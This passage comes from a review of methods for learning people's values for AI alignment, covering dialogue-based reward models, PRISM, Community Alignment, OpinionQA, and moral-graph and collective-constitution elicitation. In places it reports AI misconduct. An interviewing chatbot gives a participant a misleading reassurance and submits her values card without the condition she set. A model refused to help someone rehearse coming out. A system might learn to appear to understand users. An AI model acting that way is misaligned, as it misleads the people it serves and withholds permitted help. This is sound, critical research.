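| Driving, dialogue | 18.5 | 65% | 0.8 |
| Driving, 30 labels | 7.1 | 79% | 4.1 |

On respect, the dialogue improved accuracy twice as much as the labels did but took twice as long, so the gain per unit of time was the same. On driving, the labels were more accurate and took less than half the time.

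Developers can't use these rates to predict what a longer session would achieve, because the first few labels usually improve a model more than later ones do. In the 16 minutes that the dialogue about respect took, a participant could have labelled about 59 recordings. The study trained networks on at most 30 labels, so it is unclear whether a network trained on 59 would have matched the dialogue or stayed near 59 per cent. The labelling times may also be too short. Everyone labelled after the dialogue, when they already knew the task and had thought about their criteria, and they would probably have been slower if they had started with the labels.

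Pooled labels have a different advantage. Once a developer has them, a new user may not need to spend any time. This would be attractive for the driving dilemmas, where the pooled network reached 77 per cent accuracy. However, its training data included labels from the nine people it was tested on, so it could be less accurate for someone new.

### Agreement between people

Blair and colleagues attribute the different rankings to how much the participants agreed with each other. Agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement), was 0.34 for respect and 0.46 for driving. When people share most of a standard, one person's labels help predict another's, so a pooled model can learn from everybody. Otherwise, pooling mixes incompatible standards, as with the hidden differences between raters discussed earlier. On this account, dialogue is most useful where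 people disagree and can each supply only a few examples.

Blair and colleagues also trained a different kind of network on pictures of the driving dilemmas. It reached 67 per cent with one person's labels and 77 per cent with everybody's, so adding other people's answers helped.

But agreement between people can't explain why the individual networks' accuracy rose from 59 per cent on respect to 79 per cent on driving, because each network learned from only one person's labels. The form of the input is a better explanation. For driving, the networks received 26 numbers that summarised each dilemma. For respect, they received a map of the grid at every step and had to learn which events mattered. When the individual networks were trained on pictures of the driving dilemmas instead, their accuracy fell to 67 per cent, about the same as the dialogue's 65. The labels' advantage on driving therefore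 owes a lot to the choice of those 26 numbers.

The pooled network's failure on respect is also weaker evidence of disagreement than it seems. Blair and colleagues stress that it had 21 times as much data as the individual networks and still did no better than guessing. But everyone labelled the same recordings, so the extra data was more opinions about the same few scenes. A kappa of 0.34 also means that participants agreed more often than chance, so a network that had learned the majority view of each kind of scene should have beaten guessing. The pooled network probably failed partly because it had seen too few scenes.

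### Small samples and unequal models

All 30 participants came from the University of Waterloo, with an average age of 24 in the first study and 26 in the second. The driving study had only nine people, so a 27-point change in one participant's accuracy would move the average by 3 points. Students at one university may also agree with each other more than members of the public do, which would make pooling look better than it is.

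A larger problem is that the two methods used very different models. The language model had been pretrained on a large amount of text, so before it read any dialogue it had already learned something about what people mean by respect and could follow a rule with exceptions. The main networks learned from the labels from scratch, with a single hidden layer of 32 units. The studies therefore compare a pretrained model given dialogue with an untrained model given labels. Giving the same language model the 30 labels in its prompt would have shown how much of the difference was due to the dialogue.

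*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) includes a test close to this, on decisions about which patient should receive a kidney. Giving language models 20 of a person's decisions hardly improved their predictions of that person's other decisions. Small networks fitted to the same 20 decisions were right 82 per cent of the time, or 76 per cent in a version that allowed for indecision. Pretraining therefore does not guarantee that a model can learn from labels. The small networks could use information in the decisions that the language models almost entirely failed to use, the reverse of what Park and colleagues found when they gave interview transcripts to a standard statistical method. If Blair and colleagues had put the labels in the language model's prompt, it might have done worse than their networks.

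The age of the language models matters too. The model that guessed people's criteria was GPT-3.5 according to the 2025 paper, but GPT-4 Turbo according to the 2024 version. Newer models would probably understand the dialogues better, though they might also get more out of labels. Blair and colleagues also didn't train an agent with the reward model, so we don't know how an agent would behave if rewarded by a model that is wrong about a third of the time.

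### One message against sixteen comparisons

*LILO* (Kobalczyk, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that one message in ordinary language can be worth as much as 8 to 16 comparisons. Its system helps a decision-maker find the best design when several outcomes matter, such as a car's weight and its safety in a crash. In each round, the system tries a batch of designs and asks the decision-maker about the results, and she answers in ordinary language. A language model then reads all her answers so far and predicts which design she would prefer in each of up to 64 pairs. A statistical model turns these predictions into a score for every possible design, with a margin of error, and uses the scores to pick the next batch.

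Kobalczyk and colleagues tested this on ten problems, including room temperature and the design of neural networks. With one message per round, the system found designs as good as or better than those found with 8 to 16 comparisons per round. The advantage was largest in the first rounds, and the methods based on comparisons later caught up.

However, the language model Llama 3.3 simulated all the decision-makers, working from a written description of the exact rule that scored the designs. Another copy of the same model read its messages. Real customers can seldom describe their preferences so precisely, and they wouldn't phrase them in the way that best suits the model reading them. The comparisons were also idealised, because the researchers calculated them from the true scores, without mistakes.

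A rough calculation shows why a message did so well under these conditions. Suppose a design has four outcomes, and the decision-maker says whether more or less of each is better, then ranks them by importance. If every combination was equally likely beforehand, the message carries 4 bits for the directions and 4.6 bits for the order. A comparison carries at most one bit, so conveying the same information would take at least nine comparisons, even without errors. Real raters make mistakes, so they would need many more. But real messages are also vaguer than the simulated ones, and the experiment can't show which of these differences matters more.

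It also leaves out effort. Kobalczyk and colleagues say that the effort of answering a question isn't straightforward to compare with that of judging pairs. If judging a pair took as long as labelling a case did in the studies by Blair and colleagues, 8 to 16 comparisons would take about two to four minutes, so a message that somebody needs five minutes to think through would save no time.

### Adding words to choices

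Developers can combine methods. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) let people correct what a model infers from their choices. A language model first lists reasons someone might choose each option in a set of moral dilemmas, then condenses these reasons into ten dimensions, such as a preference for keeping matters private. After a participant chooses, the system shows her in words what it would conclude from her choice. She can remove a conclusion or change its strength.

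The system combines both sources in one estimate. Let θ be the weights she gives to the ten dimensions, u the difference between the two options on those dimensions in a given choice, and s equal to 1 if she picked the first option and −1 if she picked the second. The estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_{\theta}\; -\sum_{t}\log\sigma\!\left(s_t\,u_t^{\top}\theta\right) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2 + \frac{\mu}{2}\lVert\theta-\bar\theta\rVert^2$$

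The first term applies the Bradley-Terry formula to her choices, where σ is the logistic function. The second keeps the weights from growing too large. The third pulls them towards θ̄, the weights implied by her corrections, and μ sets how strongly. If μ is zero, the model learns only from her choices.

Wojtowicz and colleagues tested this in two preregistered experiments, with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films. Limiting the model to the ten dimensions improved its predictions of new choices, and people's corrections could improve those predictions further. This is better evidence than the simulated messages because real people made both the choices and the corrections. It also suggests that words can help even when a model already has someone's choices, by indicating which of many differences between two options led to the choice.

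Some people don't explain their preferences in writing, though. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) describes a system for deciding which patients should have priority for a new heart. Users compared pairs of patients and could explain their answers, but only 13 of 26 wrote even one explanation. In one version of the system, a simple model fitted to the user's comparisons decides whenever it predicts a clear preference, and a language model that also reads the user's explanations handles the closer cases.

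### Tests on a language model's own replies

Chatbot replies can differ in far more ways than orchards, kidneys or car designs, so methods that work for those may not work for replies. Wojtowicz and colleagues also applied their method to chatbot replies, as an illustration without participants' corrections. Even with 15 dimensions, it captured only 6 per cent of the variation between replies, compared with 14 to 17 per cent for dilemmas, films and wines. The best possible set of 15 dimensions would have captured about seven times as much of the variation between replies, so the list of reasons missed most of the largest differences. Some of those differences may not matter to anyone, but a short list of named values could easily leave out something that does.

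An advantage of labels is that people can give them without naming any feature. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (2025) adapts a model's replies to a user after a few pairwise choices. In its tests, some participants picked the replies they preferred, while others chose on behalf of an assigned persona. Only the first condition provides much evidence about people's own values, because a persona's preferences come from a written description, like those of the simulated decision-makers in *LILO*.

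To test whether people's stated values help predict which chatbot replies they prefer, researchers need a baseline that accounts for what most people like. If most users like clear and accurate replies, a dialogue in which someone asks for clarity and accuracy will predict her ratings well but give the developer no new information about her. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) uses such a baseline in a study of 1,309 people who had rated replies in at least four conversations. A pooled model first predicts which replies in a new conversation a person will rate higher, using only features of the replies. The researchers then add one kind of information about the person at a time, including her stated priorities, and measure how many more pairs the model orders correctly. Blair and colleagues had no such baseline for respect, because their pooled model did no better than guessing.

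## What existing rating datasets and survey benchmarks record and leave out

Many researchers train and test models on public datasets that others collected, as Sorensen and colleagues did when they compared past ratings with demographics. A model can then learn only from the questions and replies that the dataset's creators showed people. The consequences are easiest to see in PRISM, because its participants rated replies and also wrote what they wanted from an AI model.

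### What PRISM recorded

At the end of 2023, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people from an online pool of paid participants for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024). The participants were born in 75 countries, but all spoke English, and the sample leans towards white, Western and educated people. Only the British and American parts of the sample roughly match the census on age, gender and ethnicity.

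Participants began with a survey about their background and their experience with language models. It asked how important they found qualities such as factual accuracy and invited them to describe their own values. They also wrote two to five sentences of instructions for an imaginary AI model.

Most then had six conversations with real models: two about anything they liked, two about something that mattered to them, and two about something controversial in their community. Up to four of the study's 21 models answered each opening message. The participant rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the researchers recorded as a score from 1 to 100. The highest-scoring model continued the conversation and offered two replies at each further turn. At the end of each conversation, participants wrote an average of 29 words about what had been good, bad or missing.

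Unlike a plain comparison, a slider records how strong a preference is, but Sorensen and colleagues discarded this information when they reduced the scores to wins and losses. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that sliders are harder to use and that one person's 60 may mean the same as another's 80.

Participants also scored replies that a model actually wrote, and people's general statements about what they value are a poor substitute for those scores. The importance participants gave a quality in the survey correlated only weakly with how much they said it had mattered in a particular conversation. The setting may explain some of this, since a person who cares a great deal about safety has little reason to think of it while asking for a recipe.

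Each score is linked to an anonymous individual, so researchers can also work out whom a given model would satisfy. Kirk and colleagues found that the model Americans picked most often would come first 45 per cent of the time when shown with three others chosen at random, so even the most popular model was usually not a person's favourite. They then let random groups of 100 people choose one model for everybody. Compared with the choices of representative groups, the models chosen by groups of white Americans tended to suit the population as a whole slightly better but non-white Americans worse, a difference that an average rating would have hidden.

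The PRISM researchers told the models to keep replies to 50 words so that people wouldn't favour answers just for being longer. The dataset therefore contains no judgements of the long, detailed answers that many people now get from chatbots.

### Agreement on truthfulness

The instructions that participants wrote are closer to an interview than the scores are, although nobody asked follow-up questions. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed all 1,500 instructions in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Hale also helped to create PRISM.) One researcher compared each answer with a list of about 50 values and recorded which ones the person asked for, rejected or had mixed feelings about.

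| Quality of the model | Asked for it | Mixed | Rejected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 729 | 0 | 0 |
| Helpfulness and warmth | 348 | 8 | 6 |
| Keeping people safe from harm | 319 | 10 | 0 |
| Human-likeness | 131 | 22 | 76 |
| Guardrails on what it will say | 106 | 18 | 38 |
| Influencing users' opinions | 12 | 5 | 265 |

Truthfulness was the only quality that close to half of the participants asked for, and nobody rejected it. But those who explained what they meant by it wanted different things. Some wanted the model to present every side so that they could decide for themselves. Others wanted claims backed by reliable sources, preferably expert consensus, and a smaller group trusted procedures such as peer review. Still others wanted knowledge even where it was unpopular, and told the model to "reject political correctness if it hinders knowledge". A reply that follows expert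 consensus would satisfy those who wanted reliable sources but might strike the last group as censorship.

It is unclear how common each view is, because most people who asked for truthfulness used only a word such as "factual" or "accurate", and Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale give no count for the different definitions. Some of the definitions are compatible, since a model can both cite its sources and describe a dispute. An interviewer could have asked each person what the model should do when experts and critics disagree.

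People disagree more openly about whether a model should seem human. Supporters wanted natural conversation, humour or affection, and one was content for the model to "create the illusion that it can empathize". Opponents wanted it to be detached, and a few found a human-sounding model creepy or feared that it would replace human relationships.

People who objected to guardrails called them censorship or complained of "watered down" answers. Some had more practical complaints. For example, a model had refused to help one participant rehearse coming out to a transphobic parent.

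Among those who mentioned guardrails, 38 people rejected them, which is 23 per cent of that group and 2.5 per cent of the whole sample. The 89 per cent who never mentioned guardrails may have any view on them. Answers averaged about 40 words, in a survey that typically took 13 minutes, so people probably wrote what came to mind first and left out whatever they took for granted.

The counts are approximate as well. When a second researcher independently coded a tenth of the answers, the two coders agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.49. The main coder had also seen a language model's codes before finishing her own.

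### How a choice hides the disagreement

Suppose a nurse and a shopkeeper have both asked for truthful answers. By "truthful", the nurse means in line with expert consensus, while the shopkeeper means that a model should report views that authorities dislike. Both ask whether a food additive is safe. One reply states that the regulator considers it safe, links to the ruling and adds that two research groups disagree. A second reply says that people should make up their own minds.

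Two raters, a nurse and a shopkeeper, both pick the reply about the regulator, the nurse because it reports the ruling and the shopkeeper because it mentions the groups that dissented. The dataset records two votes for the reply but not the different reasons behind them. If training later produces a version that leaves out the dissenting groups, the nurse will find it just as truthful, but the shopkeeper will suspect the model of hiding something.

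One PRISM participant asked about the safety of COVID vaccines and dismissed the correct replies as propaganda. A developer who saw only the scores couldn't tell whether this person distrusted the replies or thought they were badly written.

Raters can also act against their own stated wishes. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked a random sample of 50 PRISM conversations and found 12 replies that made factual claims. Nine of these contained at least one error, and in two cases the user had preferred the reply with the most errors. The models date from 2023, so their error rate is a poor guide to current ones, and two cases are too few to show how often this happens. But a rater of any model may reward a mistake she can't spot, even if she values truth above everything else.

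Many participants attached conditions to their wishes, for example that the model should never sound human "unless otherwise asked". A single choice between two replies can't record such a condition. Conditions were common partly because the survey question invited participants to say how the model should behave in different contexts.

### Wider choices in Community Alignment

Raters can choose only among the replies they are shown. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the model writes four secular replies, a religious user's choice among them doesn't show whether they wanted a religious one.

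To find out how often this happens, the researchers, most of them at Meta, used two contrasts that earlier work had found in the long-running World Values Survey. One sets religion and tradition against reason and social change ("secular-rational" values). The other sets economic and physical security ("survival" values) against individual autonomy ("self-expression").

Researchers wrote 60 everyday requests and prepared three replies to each, usually one for each side of one of two contrasts and one balanced reply. A standard model, Llama 3.3, produced a fourth. Nationally representative samples totalling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India then chose their favourite replies. Within every country, choices varied widely on both contrasts.

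When 21 language models answered the same requests in English, nearly all their answers leaned towards secular-rational and self-expression values. Only 41 per cent of people's scores fell within the range of the models' answers. This comparison excludes every case in which someone chose the Llama reply, so it underrepresents people who were happy with a model's usual answer and may make the mismatch look larger than it is.

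Asking one model the same question four times added little variety in values. On average, 15 per cent of sets of four replies included one expressing traditional values, and 30 per cent included one expressing survival values. When Zhang and colleagues told the model to write all four replies together and make them "represent diverse values", without naming any, the shares rose to 60 and 53 per cent.

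The extra variety made a large difference in training. The researchers had GPT-4o stand in for a person who holds a given value and choose the reply that best fitted it for each of a set of opening messages from PRISM. After fine-tuning on PRISM's original replies, a model expressed the value better than its untrained version only about half the time, as expected by chance. With the more varied replies, it did so in about 70 to 90 per cent of comparisons. GPT-4o made the choices and also judged the results, so the experiment isolates the effect of the replies but doesn't measure whether people would notice the change.

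Zhang and colleagues used this method to collect a new dataset, Community Alignment. The table compares it with PRISM and with HH, an early Anthropic dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness.

| | HH | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Raters | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Median conversations per rater | unknown | 6 | 26 |
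| Raters per prompt | 1 | 1 | at least 10 on 2,582 prompts |
| Written comments | none | on each conversation | on 44% of comparisons |

In both newer datasets a "comparison" can involve four replies, so these numbers are not counts of pairs. Community Alignment has more people and more choices than PRISM, but its raters picked one favourite without using a slider, so it doesn't directly record how strong a preference was.

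Ten people's ratings of the same prompt show how far people differ. PRISM could show this only where participants happened to ask nearly the same thing. But the ratings still don't distinguish raters who firmly disagree from raters who are wavering. The written reasons help a little. One rater preferred a reply for its "measured advice" and for recognising that each child develops at their own pace. This explains one choice, but nobody asked whether the rater would still want measured advice if the child were ill.

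A language model still determines which values the replies represent. The new instruction produced no reply with survival values in nearly half of the sets, and it may miss values outside the two contrasts.

### How alignment papers treat values

Researchers who use these datasets seldom say what they take values to be. The review by Smart and colleagues puts figures on this.

| Finding | Share | Agreement between annotators |
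|---|---|---|
| Does not define or describe values | 79% | 75% |
| Treats values as measurable | 90% | 89% |
| Uses preferences as a stand-in for values | 82% | 86% |
| Treats values as static | 53% | 51% |

The last row is weak evidence because annotators, who could answer "static", "dynamic" or "not applicable", agreed only about half of the time. Smart and colleagues put overall agreement between annotators at around 85 per cent, but the 15 figures they list average 70 per cent.

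The result on preferences is partly due to how the reviewers found papers. They started from four well-known works on training models with human feedback, collected papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited those works, and prioritized the most cited. Research that grew out of preference ratings will naturally rely on preferences. The review describes this influential line of research. A search that began with surveys or public consultations would probably have given different shares.

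The review's figures on rater pools are inconsistent. According to the review, 29 of the 94 papers gave the number of raters, yet 77 per cent of the papers with human raters did not. If 29 papers made up the remaining 23 per cent, about 126 papers would have used human raters, more than the whole sample. The percentage may count annotators' answers rather than papers, since two people read each paper. The count of 29 is easier to interpret. The other 65 papers gave no number, but some of them used language models as judges and had no human raters to count.

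Papers that gave the number of contributors usually had fewer than 100, though one project had 13,000. Smart and colleagues also report that 91 per cent of papers did not refer to any specific group of people whose values a model should follow. For a reader who wants to know whose judgement a model reflects, that omission matters more than a missing definition of values, because a definition would not show who supplied them.

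### Comparing models with survey respondents

Survey benchmarks use answers from a known population. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, built OpinionQA from 1,498 multiple-choice questions that the Pew Research Center had asked panels of Americans. For each question, they took the probabilities a model assigned to the answer letters as its distribution of answers. They compared this distribution with those of the whole panel and of 60 groups, such as Democrats or people over 65.

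The comparison takes the order of the options into account. If everyone in a group answers "a great deal", a model that answers "a fair amount" is closer to the group than one that answers "not at all". For a question with N ordered options, the score is

$$A = 1 - \frac{W(D_{\text{model}}, D_{\text{people}})}{N-1}$$

Here W is the smallest average distance, measured in answer options, that answers must move to turn one distribution into the other. A score of 1 means the two distributions are identical, and the benchmark averages the scores over all questions.

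In the earlier example about telling grieving people the truth, half of the model's answers had to move by one to four options, so W is 0.95 and the score is 1 − 0.95/4, or 0.76.

The nine models that Santurkar and colleagues tested are long out of date, but one result shows why the whole distribution of answers matters. text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback, often gave more than 99 per cent of the probability to a single option. It gave the typical Democrat's view almost every time and left out the variety of views among Democrats. Judged only by its most likely answers, it would have seemed to represent Democrats well.

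The benchmark results also suggest that missing raters may affect which opinions a model reflects. People over 65 were among the groups whose opinions the models matched worst, and OpenAI had reported that almost none of the raters for a related model were that old. Santurkar and colleagues could not confirm that the lack of older raters caused the mismatch, because OpenAI had not published who rated its commercial models.

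Durmus and colleagues extended the approach to international surveys with GlobalOpinionQA, also in 2023, so that developers can compare a model's answers with those of people in different countries. On either benchmark, a model that closely matches public opinion also matches the public's prejudices, and no model can match two groups that disagree. Santurkar and colleagues therefore present OpinionQA as a way to detect whose views a model misses, and advise against treating the score as a target.

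For standard comparisons, surveys have advantages that ratings and interviews lack. Experts choose the topics and word the questions carefully, and weights can correct for underrepresented groups. Researchers can put the same question to a new model in minutes, or to a new sample of people ten years later, and see any change directly in the answers. Ratings also allow standard comparisons, but each rating applies only to the replies that people saw. PRISM's scores for 2023 models can't show how people would rate a current model, although researchers can reuse its prompts with new replies, as Zhang and colleagues did.

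### Whether multiple-choice answers carry over to conversation

Few people give a chatbot a questionnaire, and a model's survey answers may not match what it says in ordinary use. For example, a model might choose "strongly agree" when asked whether an assistant should tell grieving people the truth, then falsely assure a bereaved daughter that nothing could have saved her father. Santurkar and colleagues raise this objection to their own survey method and leave the question open.

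In their own data, several models declined to answer multiple-choice questions as little as 1 to 2 per cent of the time, even though developers had encouraged these models to avoid taking sides on contentious issues. The format seems to have drawn out opinions that the models might not have offered in conversation.

A 2025 study by Shen, Clark and Mitra, summarised by Hegemann and colleagues, found discrepancies between the values that models stated and the actions they selected when those values were at stake. The models still had to select from given actions, however, so the study compared one kind of forced choice with another.

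Zhang and colleagues examined free-form answers and found a lean that resembles part of the earlier survey results. In OpinionQA, OpenAI's models trained with human feedback best matched liberal, educated and less religious people. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the 21 newer models leaned towards secular-rational values when they answered everyday requests in English. Together, the results suggest that a broad lean can appear in both survey and free-form answers. They are weaker evidence about particular opinions, because the studies used different models and questions. The lean also varied with language, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values.

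A direct test would put the same issue to the same model in both formats, then compare the option it chooses with the position that readers find in its free-form replies. Interpreting the replies takes more work than reading off probabilities. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o to do this, and it matched the intended labels on 80 to 91 per cent of the replies they had prepared. Errors of that size could be mistaken for a difference between the formats, so people would need to check at least some of the judgements.

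### Asking users whether a system shares their values

Matching a population's answers doesn't show that individual users feel well served. In October 2026, Hegemann and colleagues published a questionnaire to measure this, the Perceived Value Alignment Scale. They gathered 1,429 items from existing questionnaires, reworded them to fit any AI system and removed duplicates. Seven experts judged how relevant the remaining items were, and about 600 people then used 106 of them to rate a system they had seen in a video or read about.

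The final questionnaire has 13 statements, which users rate from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). Eight measure whether the system seems to understand what matters to the user, such as "knows why I prefer a certain action". The other five measure whether its behaviour reflects the user's values. These are worded negatively, as in "led me away from what I wanted", so the researchers reverse their scores. They average each group separately, then average the two results. A shorter version has six statements.

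The separate scores can reveal different problems. The teacher whose assistant refused the student's extension might accept that it understood his usual rules, but would score it low for what it did. Another assistant might do the right thing without giving its user any sense that it understood why.

To check that the scale responds to real differences, the researchers showed people a self-driving car that turned either carefully or riskily, and a travel assistant that planned a budget trip either to London, England, or mistakenly to London, Ontario. Scores for behaviour differed by 0.8 standard deviations between the two cars and by almost 1 between the two travel assistants. Scores for understanding differed less, by about 0.2 and 0.5.

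Planning a trip to the wrong city is mostly a failure of competence, though, and users would object to it whatever their values. The behaviour score also correlated at 0.67 with a measure of how reliable and competent people found the system. A harder test would be whether users with different priorities give different scores to two competent assistants that weigh honesty and kindness differently. The participants were English speakers in the United States and Britain, and they judged systems they had only watched or read about.

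Hegemann and colleagues suggest that people could use the scale to judge simulations of themselves, which would add a check that accuracy on survey questions can't provide. They also propose training reward models to predict users' scores instead of their choices between replies. They warn that a system trained this way may learn to appear to understand users without any real understanding, and recommend pairing the scores with measures of behaviour that don't depend on the user's impression.

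## Turning interviews and votes into written principles for a model

The best-known way to train a model on written principles is Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022. Its constitution is a list of instructions such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". During training, the model writes pairs of replies, and a language model picks the reply in each pair that better fits a principle. The constitution is the same for every user, unlike the personal reward models built from dialogue.

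*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that written principles make it easier for the public to understand and debate a model's values. But whoever writes the principles has to decide which remarks to keep, which ones mean the same thing and how to word the result.

### From an interview to a values card

Klingefjord and colleagues designed Moral Graph Elicitation, in which a chatbot interviews people about their values and participants then judge which values are wiser. OpenAI funded the work, and Lowe worked there for most of the project. The trial's 500 participants matched the US population on age, sex and political affiliation. The whole process took a median of 15 minutes, so the conversations were much shorter than a long interview.

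Participants picked one of three requests to ChatGPT and described what it should consider in its reply. One request came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, one from a parent whose ten-year-old refused to do his homework, and one from someone asking about the weapons of the January 6th rioters. A chatbot running on GPT-4 then interviewed participants to find out what they pay attention to when making such choices. If they answered with a slogan or a rule, it could ask what good the rule protected, when they had lived by it, or whom they admired for living by it. It then wrote a values card with a title, a one-sentence instruction and a short list of things to pay attention to. Participants could ask for changes, and 97 per cent ended up with a card.

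The published transcript of one interview about abortion shows how much a participant's answer can change during the conversation. The participant first said that a girl considering an abortion shouldn't have one, because life is sacred to God and it would be murder. When the chatbot asked about her own experience, she said she had once thought she was pregnant in college and would have had an abortion, even though she was already a Christian. She remembered being scared and not considering the full outcome. Since then, she said, she had matured in her faith and was no longer pro-choice. She now thinks about how others would feel and looks to the Bible for guidance.

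The chatbot summed this up in a card called "Religious Adherence", an instruction for ChatGPT to help users follow their religious beliefs. The card lists feelings of loyalty and blessing, actions that fit the beliefs, the consequences of not following them, and situations where they guide decisions. It leaves out her fear, her concern for others and her change of mind.

She approved the card only for Christian users, because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist to follow their faith would violate her own. The chatbot replied that the card was specific to her and wouldn't guide conversations with all users, but she still said no. It then asked her to consider only her own conversations with ChatGPT, and she answered, "Yes but only with fellow Christians." The chatbot thanked her and submitted the card without that condition.

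The reassurance was also misleading. According to the Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*, a 2023 report on the same trial by the researchers' own organisation, the aim was one model for Republicans, Democrats and people around the world. The participant therefore accepted the card while misunderstanding its purpose, though one transcript can't show how often this happened.

### From cards to a moral graph

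To combine the cards, the researchers asked participants which values were wiser than others in a particular context. They defined a value as wiser than another if someone who learns to choose by it no longer needs the other in that context. The wiser value might clarify what mattered about the old one or balance it with another concern. In the parent's case, participants judged "Igniting Curiosity" wiser than "Inspiring Discipline" because they saw discipline as a way to give the child a sense of achievement and thought curiosity did this better. They didn't rank curiosity against a healthy family environment, since each matters in its own way.

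GPT-4 wrote short stories about people who had moved from one value to another. Each participant read three and judged whether the person had become wiser. Where most participants agreed, the researchers added a link from the less wise value to the wiser one. The resulting moral graph has 85 values and 100 links, each tied to a context such as "When advising someone in distress". In the 2023 report, disagreement about which value was wiser eliminated only 2 of 71 candidate links.

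The stories may partly explain that agreement, because the researchers had GPT-4 present each change as a plausible gain in wisdom. They acknowledge that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) gives some reason for concern, although it had only 53 participants and used a chatbot instructed to shift their moral judgements.

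The researchers then ranked the values in each context with PageRank, an algorithm developed for ranking web pages. A value scores highly if people judge it wiser than other values that score highly themselves:

$$PR(v) = \frac{1-d}{N} + d\sum_{u \to v}\frac{PR(u)}{L(u)}$$

Here N is the number of values, the sum covers every value u that people judged less wise than v, and L(u) is the number of values they judged wiser than u. The constant d is usually 0.85.

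Suppose people discussing the bereaved daughter judge "be frank if she asks" wiser than both "always be blunt" and "never upset anyone". They also judge "find out how much she wants to know tonight" wiser than "be frank if she asks". Frankness wins two comparisons and finding out wins one, but finding out also receives part of frankness's score. Rescaled to add up to 1, the scores are 0.41 for finding out, 0.34 for frankness and about 0.13 for each of the other two.

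This lets later participants build on earlier judgements, but it assumes that those judgements carry over along a chain of comparisons. Nobody in the example compared finding out with bluntness, and a single comparison at the end of a chain decided the winner. Klingefjord and colleagues report that the assumption seems to hold for at least one step and call for more research.

The card about religious adherence ended up in the graph's religion branch. The top value there was "Faith-anchored personal growth", under which ChatGPT should consider the person's own relationship with their faith and the importance of their conscience. The researchers see this as progress from an ideological statement towards a value that many people can share. But a model following it could support a Christian whose conscience permits an abortion, and the participant had called abortion murder. The paper doesn't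 report whether she endorsed the top value.

### Experience and fairness

Klingefjord and colleagues also tested whether values from people with relevant experience would rise in the rankings without anyone naming experts in advance. They used a language model to find 60 conversations in which participants said they had had or considered an abortion. These conversations produced 20 different values. The most common, "Informed Autonomy", came up in 22 per cent of the conversations, or about 13. As more participants' judgements came in, it rose to the top of the PageRank ranking but slipped slightly in a simple count of votes.

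The result is promising, but it covers only one value on one subject. Most of the 60 conversations produced other values, so people with experience did not agree. The woman in the transcript had experience too, since she had once been ready to have an abortion, but her card lost to another. The result shows that a view common among people with experience can rise, but it doesn't show that the process identifies expertise.

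About 89 per cent of participants felt well represented by the process, 75 per cent gained respect for the other participants and 70 per cent learned something about their values. The researchers compared these ratings with those of two other representative samples of 300 people, who used Polis, a platform where people vote on each other's statements. One sample discussed general rules for a chatbot and the other the abortion request. The interview process scored higher on every relevant question. However, people might rate a personal conversation highly regardless of how their answers are used. Nobody had tried a model trained on the graph either, and the Meaning Alignment Institute expects satisfaction to fall once moral graphs have real consequences.

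The researchers describe another result in two ways. In the main text, 89 per cent of participants thought their value had ended up in a fair position between a wiser and a less wise neighbour. In an appendix, 89 per cent of those with a less wise value endorsed the winning value over their own. The first description supports a weaker conclusion, because someone can accept a ranking as fair without preferring the winner.

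### Principles from votes

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, used Polis to write a constitution from public votes and then trained a model on it. They announced the results in 2023, and *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the method in full. The participants were 1,002 American adults, selected to match the population on age, gender, income and region. They also had to have already read or talked about generative AI, because a pilot without this requirement had produced poor data.

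Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, choosing "agree", "disagree" or "pass". The researchers removed duplicate, nonsensical, offensive or irrelevant statements, which left 275. They also removed requests that a constitution couldn't fulfil, such as for the AI to report illegal activity.

An algorithm then sorted participants into two opinion groups by their votes. Each statement's score was the product of the estimated shares of each group that would agree with it:

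$$GAC(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

If 90 per cent of one group and 85 per cent of the other agree with a statement, its score is 0.77. If 95 and 60 per cent agree with a second statement, its score is 0.57. The cut-off was about 0.72, so the second statement would fail even though most people in both groups support it. The researchers chose this cut-off to get 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution.

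*Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes the process as a kind of majority rule. The scoring is stricter than a simple majority, but it protects only the groups the algorithm finds. If members of a small religious minority are spread across both groups, a statement can pass even if they all object to it. The method also favours statements that hardly anyone would reject. Klingefjord and colleagues cite the example "Choose the response that has the most good qualities", which gives a model almost no guidance.

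Three researchers merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. The resulting constitution shared about half its ideas with Anthropic's, but emphasized impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities more. Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitution. Both models learned from the same human ratings of helpfulness, so the principles did not entirely replace ratings.

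| Measure | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, Elo score from raters | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Social bias (BBQ) | lower on all nine dimensions | higher |
| Match with Americans' political opinions (OpinionQA) | 2–3 points lower for every group | higher |

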